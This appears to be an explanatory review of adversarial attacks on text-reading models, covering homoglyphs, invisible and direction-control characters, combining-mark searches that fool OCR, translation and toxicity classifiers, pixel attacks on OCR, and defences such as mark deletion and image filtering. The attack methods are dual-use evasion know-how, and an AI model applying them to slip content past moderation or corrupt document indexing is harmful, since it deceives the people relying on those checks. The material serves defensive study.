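# Adversarial training for OCR and text-vision models, and the risk of invariance-based adversarial examples

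## What does a text-reading model see, and why is text rendered first?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer searches for small input changes that cause the current model to make mistakes, then trains it to give the intended output on the changed inputs. The method is relevant to systems that read text as an image. Some language systems do this even with digital text, which they first render as an image for an optical character recognition (OCR) model or another vision model to read. Rendering protects these systems against tricks that use hidden differences in encoding, but leaves them exposed to small visible marks, such as stray accents, that people mostly ignore. Training on text with such marks is one proposed remedy.

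A model adversarially trained to keep the same reading as marks are added to text may keep that reading even after the marks have changed the words or made them illegible. An input that people now read differently but the model reads as before is called an invariance-based adversarial example.

### One word, several encodings

Computers store nearly all modern text in Unicode, which gives each character a number called a code point. A font supplies the character's shape. Different code points can have the same shape, as with the Latin letter a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430). Such look-alikes are called homoglyphs. Other code points, called zero-width characters, have no shape, so a sentence can hold any number of them without looking different. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes an attack that uses zero-width characters and identifies 24 that an attacker could use.

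Here are three ways to store one short word:

| On the screen | In the file | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| paypal | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | none, all Latin letters |
| paypal | U+0070 **U+0430** U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | the first "a" is Cyrillic |
| paypal | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 **U+200B** U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | a zero-width space follows the "y" |

This mismatch between encoded text and its appearance is called the visualization gap. A person sees the left column, while an ordinary language model receives the middle one through a tokenizer, a program that cuts the sequence into pieces and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. A piece with a Cyrillic letter in the middle of a Latin word may be rare in the vocabulary or missing from it, so the model works from a poor representation or a placeholder for "unknown". In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and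 colleagues (2021) asked Google Translate to translate "paypal" into Russian, and it returned "PayPal". When they replaced the Latin letter with the Cyrillic one, it returned the Russian word for "father".

Invisible characters disrupt models by splitting words. An English–French model was given the sentence "And I think about my father" with a single zero-width joiner after the first letter of "about". Its translation contained "un bout de course", presumably because the tokenizer had separated "bout" from the "a". The translation's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100, dropped from 100 to 19.3.

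Boucher and colleagues used two more tricks of this kind. The first uses Unicode control characters that set the direction of writing, which exist because English and Arabic can share a line. In one example, the screen showed an instruction to send money to "account 1234", but the file stored the digits as 4321, and the French translation used 4321. The second trick inserts junk letters, each followed by a backspace, that stay in the file but don't appear on screen. It cut a toxicity classifier's score for "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%.

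Search chatbots still had this weakness in 2023. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, compared the answers Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to clean inputs with those it gave to altered ones. A measure of textual overlap between the two fell by 85% with homoglyphs and by 92% with a control character that reverses the writing direction.

A developer can write cleaning rules that delete zero-width characters, resolve backspaces and put letters into display order. Homoglyphs are harder to handle this way, because someone has to compile a table of which characters look alike across Unicode, which had 143,859 characters in 2021. Boucher suggests the shortcut of looking for words that mix scripts, since people rarely write them. This misses look-alikes within one script, such as the capital I that replaces the lowercase l in "paypaI.com", which scammers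 used as early as July 2000.

Rendering, which means drawing the encoded text as an image with a given font, size and canvas, replaces most of these rules. Write R(x) for the image that a string x produces. If R(x) = R(x′), any fixed model f that receives only the image must give the same output for both strings, f(R(x)) = f(R(x′)). Zero-width characters meet this condition in any font that leaves them blank, and homoglyphs meet it when the font uses exactly the same shape for both characters. If the shapes differ by even a few pixels, the guarantee no longer holds, and the model may read the two images differently.

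### Three front ends

A system's text-reading front end turns text, or an image of text, into the representation the rest of the system uses. Three designs matter here, and only two involve pixels.

The oldest design renders the text, runs OCR on the image, and passes the resulting clean string to an ordinary language model, which needs no retraining because it still receives text. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) explains that modern OCR reads line by line, assigning a whole sequence of labels to an image of variable width, rather than identifying letters one at a time.

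A vision model can also skip the intermediate string. In *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) rendered each source sentence as a grayscale strip and used a sliding window to cut it into overlapping, full-height slices. They turned each slice into a vector with a small convolutional block (a layer of learned local filters) and a linear projection. They then used these vectors in place of token embeddings in a standard translation model and trained the whole system together on translation pairs. A variant without the convolutional block is similar to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them like words, though standard vision transformers use square patches that do not overlap.

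On clean text, translating from rendered images usually gives slightly worse results. With about 200,000 training sentences per language, the main visual model beat the best text model from German (35.1 BLEU against 33.6) but trailed it by 0.4 to 1.3 points from six other languages. When Salesky and colleagues replaced every character that had a look-alike, the Russian–English visual model's score barely changed, while the text model's fell towards zero.

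They also tried adding accents, which does change the rendered image. Arabic normally omits most vowel marks, and writing them in alters between 1% and 5% of the pixels. The visual model lost at most 4 BLEU, while the text model lost up to 31. But a linguistic tool placed the marks according to Arabic grammar, and nobody searched for the marks that would hurt the model most, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do against an adversary.

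In *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022), a pixel-based model called PIXEL also withstood most spelling and look-alike attacks better than BERT, a widely used text model, though each setting was run only once. *MIXAR* (2026) extends the approach to a model that generates text in several languages and scripts. As the share of substituted letters rose, the model's accuracy on English tasks fell more gradually than that of tokenizer-based models. The image barely changed even when every attackable letter was swapped.

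The third design is a neural encoder, a model that learns features directly from code points. The standard example is the model in *CANINE* (2021), which has no fixed vocabulary. It passes each code point through several hash functions, looks up a learned vector for each hash value and joins the vectors together. It can therefore accept any Unicode character, even one absent from its training data. But it receives no pixels, and it uses several hash functions to make it unlikely that two code points share a representation, so Latin a and Cyrillic а start out as unrelated as a and q. Training could teach the model to treat them alike if the data contained enough examples, but the design doesn't ensure this. Boucher makes the same point about dictionary-free embeddings in general, and adds that reordering tricks would still work even if a model handled every invisible character properly, because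 the letters would still arrive in the wrong order.

### The renderer becomes part of the model

When a model reads text as images, the font changes its input, even if the text and weights stay the same. A font designer can draw zero-width characters as visible symbols, and a font that lacks a character will usually show a placeholder box, so which changes are "invisible" also depends on the renderer. Salesky and colleagues tuned the size and spacing of the window. In one German–English series, changing only those two settings produced scores from 30.3 to 33.9 BLEU. Font size made little difference as long as the letters stayed sharp, which for visually dense scripts meant at least 10 points.

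When a model's input has a fixed size, the program has to split long text across several canvases, because shrinking it to fit would make it hard to read. A cut through a letter destroys it, and a cut between two letters of a word removes context that would have helped the model recognise them. The blank strip at the edge of a canvas can also become a false space when the program joins the pieces. Reproducing a robustness result requires all of these details as well as the model's weights.

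Rendering also moves the visualization gap without entirely removing it. The defender's software may draw the text in a different font from the one the human reader sees, so two characters that look identical on the reader's phone can differ in the image the model receives.

### OCR as a general defence

Boucher and colleagues proposed rendering text and then reading it with OCR as a "catch-all defense" against all four of their tricks. They tested it on English–French translation, using the 500 adversarial examples they had already made with each trick. For each example, a script resolved the control characters and drew the result in Unifont, a font with very broad Unicode coverage. Tesseract, an OCR engine they had tuned on Unifont, then read the image, and its output went to the unchanged translation model.

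The defence stopped all attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and weakened most of the homoglyph attacks. It also lowered the BLEU score on clean text by 6.2%, because Tesseract sometimes misread it. A deployed system would risk these errors on every benign input, though a better OCR engine should reduce them.

The perfect score on three of the four tricks is weak evidence of Tesseract's robustness, because the images for those inputs should have matched the clean ones. The script had undone the reorderings and deletions before rendering the text, and the invisible characters left no trace in Unifont. Only the homoglyphs tested Tesseract's character recognition. It misread them more often than normal letters, and the protection weakened as their number grew.

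A larger gap in the test is that the attack program built its examples against the translation model alone, before OCR was added. An attacker who knew about the OCR step would look for inputs that the OCR engine misreads, but the experiment didn't test such an attacker. Boucher restates the experiment in 2024 with the same figures, so the evidence for the claim still comes from one translation model and one OCR engine.

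### Who can change what

An attacker of a text-reading model may control either the encoded text or the image. One who controls only the text, for instance by typing into a comment box or sending a string to a service, can change the pixels only through characters that Unicode contains and the font can draw. The defender chooses the font, draws the image, and can inspect or delete characters beforehand. An attacker who supplies the image, such as a scanned contract or a photographed sign, can change any pixel by any amount, and the defender has no code points to clean. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* concerns this second kind of attack. A model that withstands one kind may not withstand the other.

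Any claim of robustness should specify which changes it covers. The perturbation set contains the changes that the attacker is assumed able to make and that training or testing covers. The perturbation budget limits their size. Boucher and colleagues counted each homoglyph or invisible character as one unit, and ran most of their attacks with budgets from zero to five. For an attacker who controls pixels, the budget usually limits how much any single pixel can change. Adversarial training searches the perturbation set for the change that most harms the current model's performance, then trains the model on the changed input with the intended output as the target.

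Human readers determine what the intended output is. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) describes an adversarial attack as a change designed to fool the system while a human observer still understands the original meaning. The true label is the human oracle, meaning what people agree an input says, and it can be "illegible". If people read the changed input as before but the model reads it differently, the input is a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the familiar kind. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the change alters what people read but not what the model outputs. For example, a Spanish reader takes "pena" (sorrow) and "peña" (rock) for different words, but a model that ignores the tilde returns "pena" for both. A model may also read illegible text, returning a definite transcription for a scrawl that people cannot decipher.

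Adversarial training assigns the original label to every input in the perturbation set, which is harmless as long as people would still give them all that label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows how a model becomes vulnerable to invariance-based adversarial examples when it is robust beyond the point where people would change the label.

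For text readers, the issue arises with combining marks, Unicode characters that each add an accent or other sign to the character before them. For example, the letter n followed by a combining tilde gives ñ. Because these marks are visible, rendering preserves them, and an attacker who controls only the encoded text can use them to disturb the image that the model reads. The simplest remedy is to delete the marks before rendering the text. Some applications can't do that without corrupting text in the languages they serve. For those, the next best proposal is adversarial training of the model that reads the text, whether it is an OCR model, a vision transformer or a neural encoder. The proposal came with a one-sentence warning that such training might teach the model to recognise characters people can no longer make out, but no experiment supported either the proposal or the warning.

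## How do small marks on rendered text make a model misread it?

A combining mark adds a few dark pixels above, below or across a letter. English readers mostly ignore these marks, but a model trained on clean print may mistake the marked letter for another. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) used these marks to attack all three kinds of text-reading front end. The attacker chooses which marks to insert in the encoded string and where, and the defender's own renderer then draws them into the image.

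Unicode defines 256 combining diacritical marks. The experiments used the 73 in the ranges that their font, Arial Unicode, supports. Most of these sit above or below the letter, and a few strike through it.

### How the search chooses marks

The attacker doesn't need the model's weights. A program submits a marked string to the model and scores the output, and the attacker wants that score to be as low as possible. The score is the model's confidence in the correct class for a classifier, or the similarity between the output and a reference translation for a translation model.

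Boucher and colleagues searched for harmful marks with differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them by recombining them. Each candidate is a list of pairs, and each pair names a mark and its position in the string. The perturbation budget, which ran from zero to five marks, sets the length of the list. For the sentence "It did not rain.", one candidate might put a tilde on the first "d", a ring under the "n" and three more marks elsewhere. A candidate can use fewer marks than the budget allows because the program skips any pair whose position is negative.

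The program starts with 32 random candidates, each a list of numbers that encode marks and their positions, and runs for 10 rounds. In each round, it makes a new version of every candidate. It computes new values by adding a scaled difference between two other candidates to a third, and each number in the original candidate has a 70% chance of being replaced by the corresponding new value. The program then queries the model with the new version and keeps whichever version gives the lower score. Adding and subtracting makes some sense for positions, because neighbouring positions are close together on the page. It makes less sense for marks, whose numbers are only their places in a list, so for marks the method is closer to trying things at random and keeping what works.

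With these settings, one search takes roughly 350 queries. "It did not rain." has 16 characters, so 73 marks allow more than a thousand single placements and more than ten trillion sets of five. Because the search tries only a tiny fraction of these, the results below are best read as a lower bound on the harm that five marks can do. An attacker with more queries would probably find more harmful sets.

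The score has no term for legibility, so only the budget limits the search. The budget caps the number of marks, but not their size or how many can fall on one letter. Boucher and colleagues used a panel of readers afterwards to test whether people could still read the results.

### What five marks did

The main target was TrOCR, an OCR model that Microsoft released in 2021. It splits an image of a line of text into patches, encodes them with a vision transformer, and uses a language model to generate the text piece by piece, based on the image and the text generated so far. Boucher and colleagues attacked TrOCR alone and as the first stage of two longer systems, one for translation and one for detecting toxic comments. They also attacked the visual translation model of Salesky and colleagues and a question-answering model built on CANINE. For each system, they made 500 adversarial examples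 at each budget.

The systems do different jobs, so the experiments use four measures:

- Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Zero means a perfect match.
- chrF compares a translation with a reference by the short runs of letters they share, on a scale up to 100.
- The toxicity classifier's score is the percentage of comments it labels correctly.
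- F1, for question answering, measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the reference answer, again up to 100.

| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrOCR alone, short English sentences | Edit distance (lower is better) | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR, then English–French translation | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| TrOCR, then toxicity classifier | Correct labels | 87.6% | 31.8% |
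| Visual German–English translation | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE question answering | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

In the two chains that begin with TrOCR, the search ran against the whole chain, including the OCR. This provides the test of OCR as a defence that *Bad Characters* lacked, and the defence failed. With only two marks, the toxicity classifier did worse than the 50% that guessing would give. It passed an insult containing the word "idiot" as harmless and flagged "I'll reply on your talk page" as toxic.

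The search measured the edit distance between TrOCR's output and the marked string, in which each mark counts as a character. A model that transcribed every letter correctly but dropped the five accents would therefore score 5, though most people would call its output perfect. If the reported 12 is this distance, the output must still differ from the clean sentence by at least 7 edits on average, because restoring the marks accounts for at most 5. Seven edits is a lot for a sentence the length of "John often meets Mary." Boucher and colleagues also plotted the distance from the clean sentence, and it too grew with the budget. So TrOCR did misread letters, though by less than the figure of 12 suggests.

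One plausible reason five marks can cause more than five errors is that each new piece of text TrOCR writes depends on the pieces before it. A wrong guess early in a word can therefore pull the following letters towards another word that fits the guess.

Visual translation coped well with Arabic vowel marks, but grammar determined where those marks went. In the new experiments, a search looked for the places where marks did the most harm. The two results also differ in language and measure, so comparing them doesn't give a clean estimate of how much the search adds. The new experiments have no control with five randomly placed marks, so we can't tell how much of the damage in the table comes from the search's choice of positions and how much any five accents would cause.

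CANINE's drop from 67.6 to 5.0 is the largest in the table but the least relevant to rendering. CANINE reads code points, so an accent is one more item in the sequence and has no visual size. Five combining marks are comparable to any other five stray characters. The result is still evidence against the idea that learned character features alone would make a model robust to such changes.

Boucher and colleagues attacked local copies of models published by Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Google, not online services. The models are also old. The toxicity classifier dates from 2020, and TrOCR, CANINE and the visual translation model date from 2021. The results show that rendering text doesn't, in principle, protect a model against visible marks, but they don't measure how badly a current document reader would do.

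Boucher and colleagues suggest that the marks could be used in lawsuits, where each side must hand over documents to the other. A party could add marks to the text before printing it. The opposing lawyers could read any page they looked at, but their OCR software would index it wrongly, so a keyword search would miss it. This would work only if the marks had the same effect after printing and scanning, which the experiments didn't test.

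### Can people still read the marked text?

To check that the marks don't change how people read the text, Boucher and colleagues recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and required at least a US high-school education. The advertisement mentioned reading and interpreting short sentences but not accents. They discarded six identical low-quality responses, leaving 194.

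Participants first retyped marked sentences "using only standard English characters". Between 93.3% and 97.9% of them typed a given sentence correctly, ignoring minor errors in punctuation and capitalization. The paper reports this range for three sentences, but the survey form and the description of the method both list five. It doesn't explain the difference, so the results for two sentences may be missing.

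Retyping is a good test of legibility because it requires people to make out every letter, but this test had no baseline on clean text. The typical mistakes were "tube" for "tub" and "John laid" for "John lay", in the sentence "John lay the ball in the box". Some people would surely have typed "laid" even without the accents, since it is grammatically correct, so it is unclear how many of the errors the marks caused.

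The instruction to use only standard English characters also told people, in effect, to treat every accent as noise. That is reasonable for English sentences, but it assumes the human oracle's judgment instead of testing it. The experiment shows that people can recover the base letters when asked to, but not how they would read a marked word in a language that uses accents. The comparison with TrOCR is uneven too, because the search scored the model against the string with the marks, while the researchers scored people against the string without them.

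In the other half of the survey, participants ticked which of 12 marked sentences were toxic. Six were toxic and six weren't, and the classifier had mislabelled half of each group. The share of people who answered correctly ranged from 80.4% to 99.5% per sentence, and from 93.8% to 99.0% on the six that the classifier got wrong. This comparison is fairer because people and the classifier did the same task and were scored against the same labels.

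It is weaker evidence of legibility, because anyone who makes out the word "idiot" can tick the box without reading the rest of the sentence. The lowest score, 80.4%, went to "this band sucks anyways", more likely because people disagree about whether such a remark is toxic than because they couldn't read it. Boucher and colleagues also picked the sentences by hand, choosing short ones and, among the toxic ones, those with milder language.

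People saw only 17 sentences, while the search produced 500 adversarial examples for each system at each budget. The survey makes it quite believable that nearly everyone can still read a short English sentence with a handful of marks added. It doesn't show that every string the search produced was readable, because the search could stack marks or strike letters out, and nobody checked the rest. Nobody tested how many marks it takes before readers begin to fail, either. That limit would be useful to know for adversarial training, which would give every such string its original label.

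### Attacks that change pixels directly

An attacker who supplies the image doesn't need combining marks. Boucher and colleagues mention an earlier attack that disguised its changes as a watermark, which works only if the attacker controls the page's background. Most work of this kind instead changes pixels across the image too slightly for people to notice.

*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* shows how this worked in 2018 against Tesseract, in a version that already used a neural network. The attacker had full access to the model. He started from an image x of a word and chose a target text t′, then looked for a new image x′ that minimised

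c · L(f(x′), t′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

The right-hand term is the squared difference between the two images, which keeps the change small. L is the model's training loss for the target text, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. For each narrow vertical step along a line of text, Tesseract gives a probability for every character and for a "blank". It then merges repeats and drops blanks, so "c, a, a, blank, t, t" becomes "cat". The loss is based on the total probability of all the sequences that collapse to the target text, and it is low when that total is high. Since every step is differentiable, the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the loss and adjust all the pixels together, here 1,000 times per image.

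The attack aimed to make Tesseract misread a word as an antonym with similar spelling, using pairs such as "hire" and "fire" or "ascend" and "descend". Across 120 such pairs in 16 font styles, Tesseract returned the chosen antonym for 79% to 97% of the words, depending on the style. On whole pages, small changes to the image changed the date of a dinner in Tesseract's output from "Tuesday, May 19" to "Thursday, May 21", and turned an announced increase in US forces into a decrease. This is worse than garbled text because the output reads normally, so readers have no reason to check it against the image.

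The attack was also brittle. Tesseract's reading of a word depends on the words around it, so the attacker had to compute a new image for each document. The images didn't fool other OCR programs. One of these, OCRopus, converts every pixel to black or white before reading, which removes almost all of a faint change. Printing and scanning mostly defeated the attack too. Changes large enough to survive scanning usually made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy, although one printed "Superiority" was read as "inferiority". Tesseract's threshold for rejecting images had little to do with what people can read, which limits its value as a safeguard. For example, Tesseract rejected a legible image of the word "implicitly" after a change smaller than most of those that succeeded.

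In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, Beerens and Higham (2023) applied pixel attacks to the smallest version of TrOCR, again with full access to the model. They used a standard test set of 1,861 handwritten lines by 128 writers. When they aimed to cause any error at all, changes they judged invisible pushed the character error rate above 1. This rate is the edit distance between the output and the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. A rate above 1 usually means the model added text that isn't there. In one example, a barely visible change turned "Thetans" into "Rhetau". A much larger, clearly visible change made the model output part of the alphabet and then repeat the same two symbols.

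Making TrOCR produce a particular wrong text was harder. Beerens and Higham picked one token (a word or a piece of a word) at random in each line and tried to replace it with the model's tenth most likely choice, leaving everything else unchanged. The best of their three methods, which adjusts the image over many small steps and stops once the target becomes the model's top choice, succeeded on 25.7% of the images. The other two succeeded on 8.5% and 8.4%. These rates are well below those for Tesseract, but the tasks are too different to rank the models. The antonyms used against Tesseract, for instance, were chosen to look like the original words, while a tenth-choice token may look nothing like the original.

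A success rate of one in four is still enough for an attacker who can choose when to attack. One of the researchers wrote "A robot may not injure a human being" by hand, and an invisible change to the image made TrOCR read "not" as "now". The researchers judged such changes invisible by inspecting the images themselves, without a reader study. The lack of a study matters less for changes this faint than for accents.

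Newer OCR systems are generative vision-language models that turn an image of a page into a formatted document. Customers of such a service see only the output text, not probabilities or gradients. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on one of these systems, DeepSeek-OCR, using only that text. The attack program makes two versions of the page, one with a random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and compares how far each transcript departs from that of the clean page. Four such patterns give a rough estimate of how to change the pixels. The attack uses at most 181 queries per page over 20 rounds. The program limits each pixel's change to 8 of the 255 brightness steps before saving the page as a JPEG.

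The attack failed on all nine English pages in the pilot. Sun and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the new transcript's similarity to the clean one fell to 0.05 or less, on a scale where 1 means identical. Attempts to rewrite chosen details on Chinese pages didn't change the output. The largest effect was on a demonstration page outside the formal test, where the transcript grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model kept repeating one passage. That page's similarity was 0.057, which still narrowly missed the threshold.

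These results don't establish that generative OCR is robust. The threshold for a successful attack is so strict that a transcript with every figure wrong could count as a failed attack if the surrounding words were intact. The search was short, and JPEG compression can erase the small differences it relies on. Nine failures are also statistically compatible with a true success rate of one in four. However, Sun and colleagues had not yet run their controls with random noise and repeated clean pages, so ordinary instability in the model may partly explain the runaway transcript. Their attack also changed only pixels, so it didn't test how DeepSeek-OCR would read a page of text with five well-placed accents.

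## Why not remove the marks before the model reads?

The easiest defence against combining marks is to delete them from the string before drawing it. Boucher and colleagues recommend a one-line rule that removes every code point from U+0300 to U+036F, and claim it "fully mitigates" the attack. They report no test of the rule, but a short argument is enough to support the claim for the attack they ran.

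Let D(x) be the string x after deletion. All 73 marks in the experiments lie inside the deleted range, so if an attacker makes x′ by adding any number of them to x, then D(x′) = D(x). The two strings render identically after deletion, and the attack fails. It also fails against CANINE, because the two sequences of code points are identical. If x is English text with no marks, D(x) = x, so the defence does not reduce accuracy on that text.

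The claim is much weaker against an attacker who knows about the rule.

### Marks that the rule misses

Unicode can store many accented letters in two ways. The letter é can be a single precomposed code point, U+00E9, or a plain e followed by a combining acute accent, U+0301. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), an annex to the Unicode standard published by the Unicode Consortium, classes the two as canonically equivalent, meaning that they represent the same character and should always look the same. The rule changes only the second form, so an attacker can still put an accented e in the image by using the first. This gives the attacker fewer options, since some combinations, such as a q with a dot above, have no single code point. The attack might therefore do less damage, but Boucher and colleagues didn't try it.

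Normalization converts equivalent strings to one standard form. Normalization Form D (NFD) splits precomposed letters into a base letter and its marks. Form C (NFC) does the same, then rejoins them wherever a suitable precomposed letter exists. To catch é, a developer has to run NFD before deleting marks. Running NFC first makes things worse, because it turns the attacker's e and accent into a precomposed é, whose accent the rule does not remove. This mistake is easy to make because the World Wide Web Consortium recommends NFC for all web content and many programs apply it to incoming text.

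Here is what survives the deletion of U+0300 to U+036F in each case:

| Input | Delete only | NFC, then delete | NFD, then delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e + U+0301 (acute accent) | e | é | e |
| é (U+00E9) | é | é | e |
| q + U+0307 (dot above) | q | q | q |
| ø (U+00F8) | ø | ø | ø |
| e + U+20DD (enclosing circle) | e in a circle | e in a circle | e in a circle |

The letters ø, the Polish ł and the Vietnamese đ survive everywhere because Unicode treats their strokes as part of the letter, so NFD does not split the strokes off.

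The circle survives because it lies outside the range the rule removes, U+0300 to U+036F. That range is only the first of five Unicode blocks containing the 256 combining marks that Boucher and colleagues count. It has 112 code points, so the rule misses the other 144 marks, more than half. Boucher and colleagues report that the font in their experiments supports none of these, so they would have been little use to an attacker there. A defender who renders text with a font that covers more of Unicode, such as the Unifont used in *Bad Characters*, is more exposed.

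*The Unicode Odyssey · Chapter 7*, an online guide, describes a wider rule as the usual recipe. It applies NFD, then deletes everything in the category Mn, Unicode's label for marks that take up no width of their own. This catches most of the 144, but not the enclosing circle, which is in a separate category with a few similar marks. It also deletes ordinary vowel signs in several Asian scripts, because they are in Mn too. For example, the Hindi word कुल (*kul*, "total") loses its vowel sign and becomes कल (*kal*, "yesterday" or "tomorrow").

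Two stronger normalization forms, NFKC and NFKD, also replace characters such as full-width letters and ligatures with loosely equivalent ones. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying these forms blindly to arbitrary text, because they can remove distinctions that matter. For example, they turn 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25.

### What deletion costs

Boucher and colleagues argue that deletion is acceptable in many settings because the marks don't carry the base meaning of the text. That is reasonable for English, but in Spanish, deletion turns *año* ("year") into *ano* ("anus"). Vietnamese uses marks for tone, so NFD followed by deletion leaves six different words all spelled *ma*: *ma* (ghost), *má* (mother), *mà* (but), *mả* (tomb), *mã* (horse) and *mạ* (rice seedling).

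Context often makes the meaning clear without the marks. A translation model would probably still render "Feliz ano nuevo" as a new-year greeting, and Vietnamese speakers sometimes leave out the marks in text messages and still understand each other. Context helps much less with a name, a search query or a single word on a form. Boucher and colleagues didn't measure how much meaning is lost in any language when the marks are removed.

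The bare rule does less harm here than the thorough one, because most Spanish text uses the precomposed ñ, which the bare rule leaves alone. But if a program has stored *año* in decomposed form, the bare rule turns it into *ano*. Two strings that look identical on the screen then reach the model as different words, which is the visualization gap that rendering was supposed to close. Applying NFD first closes that gap, but removes the tilde from both strings.

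Deleting the marks can remove meaning from English text too. The deleted range includes U+0336, which draws a line through a character, and people use it to cross out words where formatting isn't available. Suppose a seller crosses out a price of $500 this way and writes $400 after it. Without the marks, the model reads both prices with nothing to show that the first was crossed out.

In all these cases, deleting the marks creates invariance-based adversarial examples, as excessive adversarial training might. The effects of a deletion rule are at least predictable, because a developer can go through a dictionary and list every pair of words it merges. This is harder to do with a trained network.

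A gentler rule would run NFC first and then delete only the marks that are left over. This keeps every accented letter that has its own code point, which covers Spanish and Vietnamese, and removes odd combinations such as a dotted q. It would still damage some languages, such as Yoruba, which puts tone marks on ẹ. Unicode has no single code point for that combination, so the rule would delete the tone mark. The rule would also let an attacker scatter é and ñ through English text. Boucher and colleagues didn't test this variant, so it's unknown how much of the attack would survive.

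### Filtering the image

None of these rules helps when the text is an image, as with the handwritten lines that Beerens and Higham altered or the printed pages in the lawsuit example.

One alternative is to clean the image before the OCR model reads it. In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) do this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then redraws it from that list. They train it only on clean images, in the hope that it will redraw the text without the attacker's changes. The OCR model needs no retraining.

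The training minimises

L = L_rec + λ · L_t

L_rec measures how far the redrawn image is from the input, and λ sets the weight of the second term, L_t. This term comes from topology, the study of properties that survive stretching, such as connectedness and holes. To compute L_t, the program treats each image in a training batch as a point. It links points that lie within a certain distance of each other, increases that distance, and records the distances at which separate groups join. It then compares these with the distances between the same images in compressed form, and L_t grows with the mismatch.

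Kumar and colleagues motivate the filter by pointing out that small perturbations leave a letter's strokes and loops intact. But L_t compares whole images with one another, so it doesn't directly measure whether the loop in an "o" stays closed. The filter may still work, but its mathematics only loosely reflects that intuition.

The filter was tested on five OCR models against an attack that hides its changes in something like a watermark. The attacker had full access to the OCR model and chose the text the model should output. The filter worked poorly on whole words, so the defense cut each word into single characters, filtered them and put the word back together.

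| OCR model | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter | Character accuracy, no filter | Character accuracy, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRNN | 100% | 79% | 48% | 71% |
| Rosetta | 100% | 44% | 70% | 86% |
| STAR-Net | 99% | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| RARE | 100% | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| TRBA | 100% | 61% | 47% | 80% |

The filter clearly helps, but the attacker still got the chosen text 44% of the time on Rosetta, the best case. Kumar and colleagues don't describe a version of the watermark attack that takes the filter into account, so these figures probably overstate how well the filter works.

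They did run such adaptive attacks on single handwritten digits and letters, using a fuller system with a second network that adjusts the filtered image to suit the classifier. One attack, BPDA, replaces any part of the defence that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation, so the attacker can compute useful changes again. It succeeded on 81% of digits and 84% of letters, compared with over 95% for both without the defence. Another, EOT, averages gradients over random transformations of the image. It succeeded on only 9% of digits and 28% of letters.

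Using both methods together gave 37% and 44%, well below BPDA alone. An attacker who has both can always drop the weaker one, so the lower figures suggest that the combined attack was badly tuned. A real attacker would use whatever works best, so the BPDA figures are the better measure of the defense, and they show little protection.

Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 98% for digits and 94% for letters, but Kumar and colleagues report no such figure for the five OCR models and no tests with accents. Their word images contained only the 52 plain upper- and lowercase English letters, so the filter was never given an ñ. It might leave an attacker's accents in place, since they are dark, solid strokes rather than faint noise. If it did remove them, it would presumably also remove the tilde from *año*.

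### Looking at the image again

A vision-language model can also request edits to an image while it is answering. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VACoT*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to do this. When the model writes a command such as "denoise", a program applies it and adds the new image to the conversation, and the model continues. It can crop, resize, rotate or flip the image, smooth out noise, or extract edges. Xu and colleagues dropped changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness, and conversion to black and white, because these made almost no difference.

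Their test, AdvOCR, has 100 questions about text that is hard for models to read, including tiny text and words hidden in AI-generated pictures. The trained model answered 55% correctly when it used its transformations and 22% when told not to. The gap may overstate the value of the transformations, because training had taught the model to rely on them. The researchers avoided this problem in a simpler test by applying the first transformation by hand for two models without the special training. GPT-5-mini rose from 13% to 23%, and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 15% to 25%.

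Each transformation adds delay because the system has to encode another image and generate more text. Xu and colleagues call the overhead "acceptable" but give no timings. They limit it by rewarding correct answers less during training when the model uses more than two commands. The model answered 67% of questions on an ordinary OCR test without any transformation, but 13% of those on AdvOCR, so the delay falls mostly on difficult images. The last stage of training alone took about 4,600 GPU-hours. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the extra delay and complexity of such systems as their reason for building the benefit into the model's weights instead in *ArmorOCR*.

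AdvOCR provides only weak evidence of how well this approach would work against a determined attacker. Xu and colleagues selected images that other models had misread, but did not search for images that would fool the new model with its transformations in use. They also report no separate result for combining marks. Some of the transformations could well hide a mark that matters. The default noise filter replaces each pixel with the median value of its neighbourhood, which removes small specks and may also remove the tilde of an ñ on a low-resolution scan.

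The table below includes some judgements that follow from how the defences work and that no experiment has yet checked.

| Defence | When it applies | What it loses | What it leaves for adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete U+0300 to U+036F | Encoded text, with added marks from this range | Strike-throughs, and accents stored as separate marks | Precomposed letters and marks from other blocks |
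| NFD, then delete all combining marks | Encoded text in languages that can do without marks | All accents, and vowel signs in scripts such as Hindi | Languages in which marks carry meaning, and letters such as ø |
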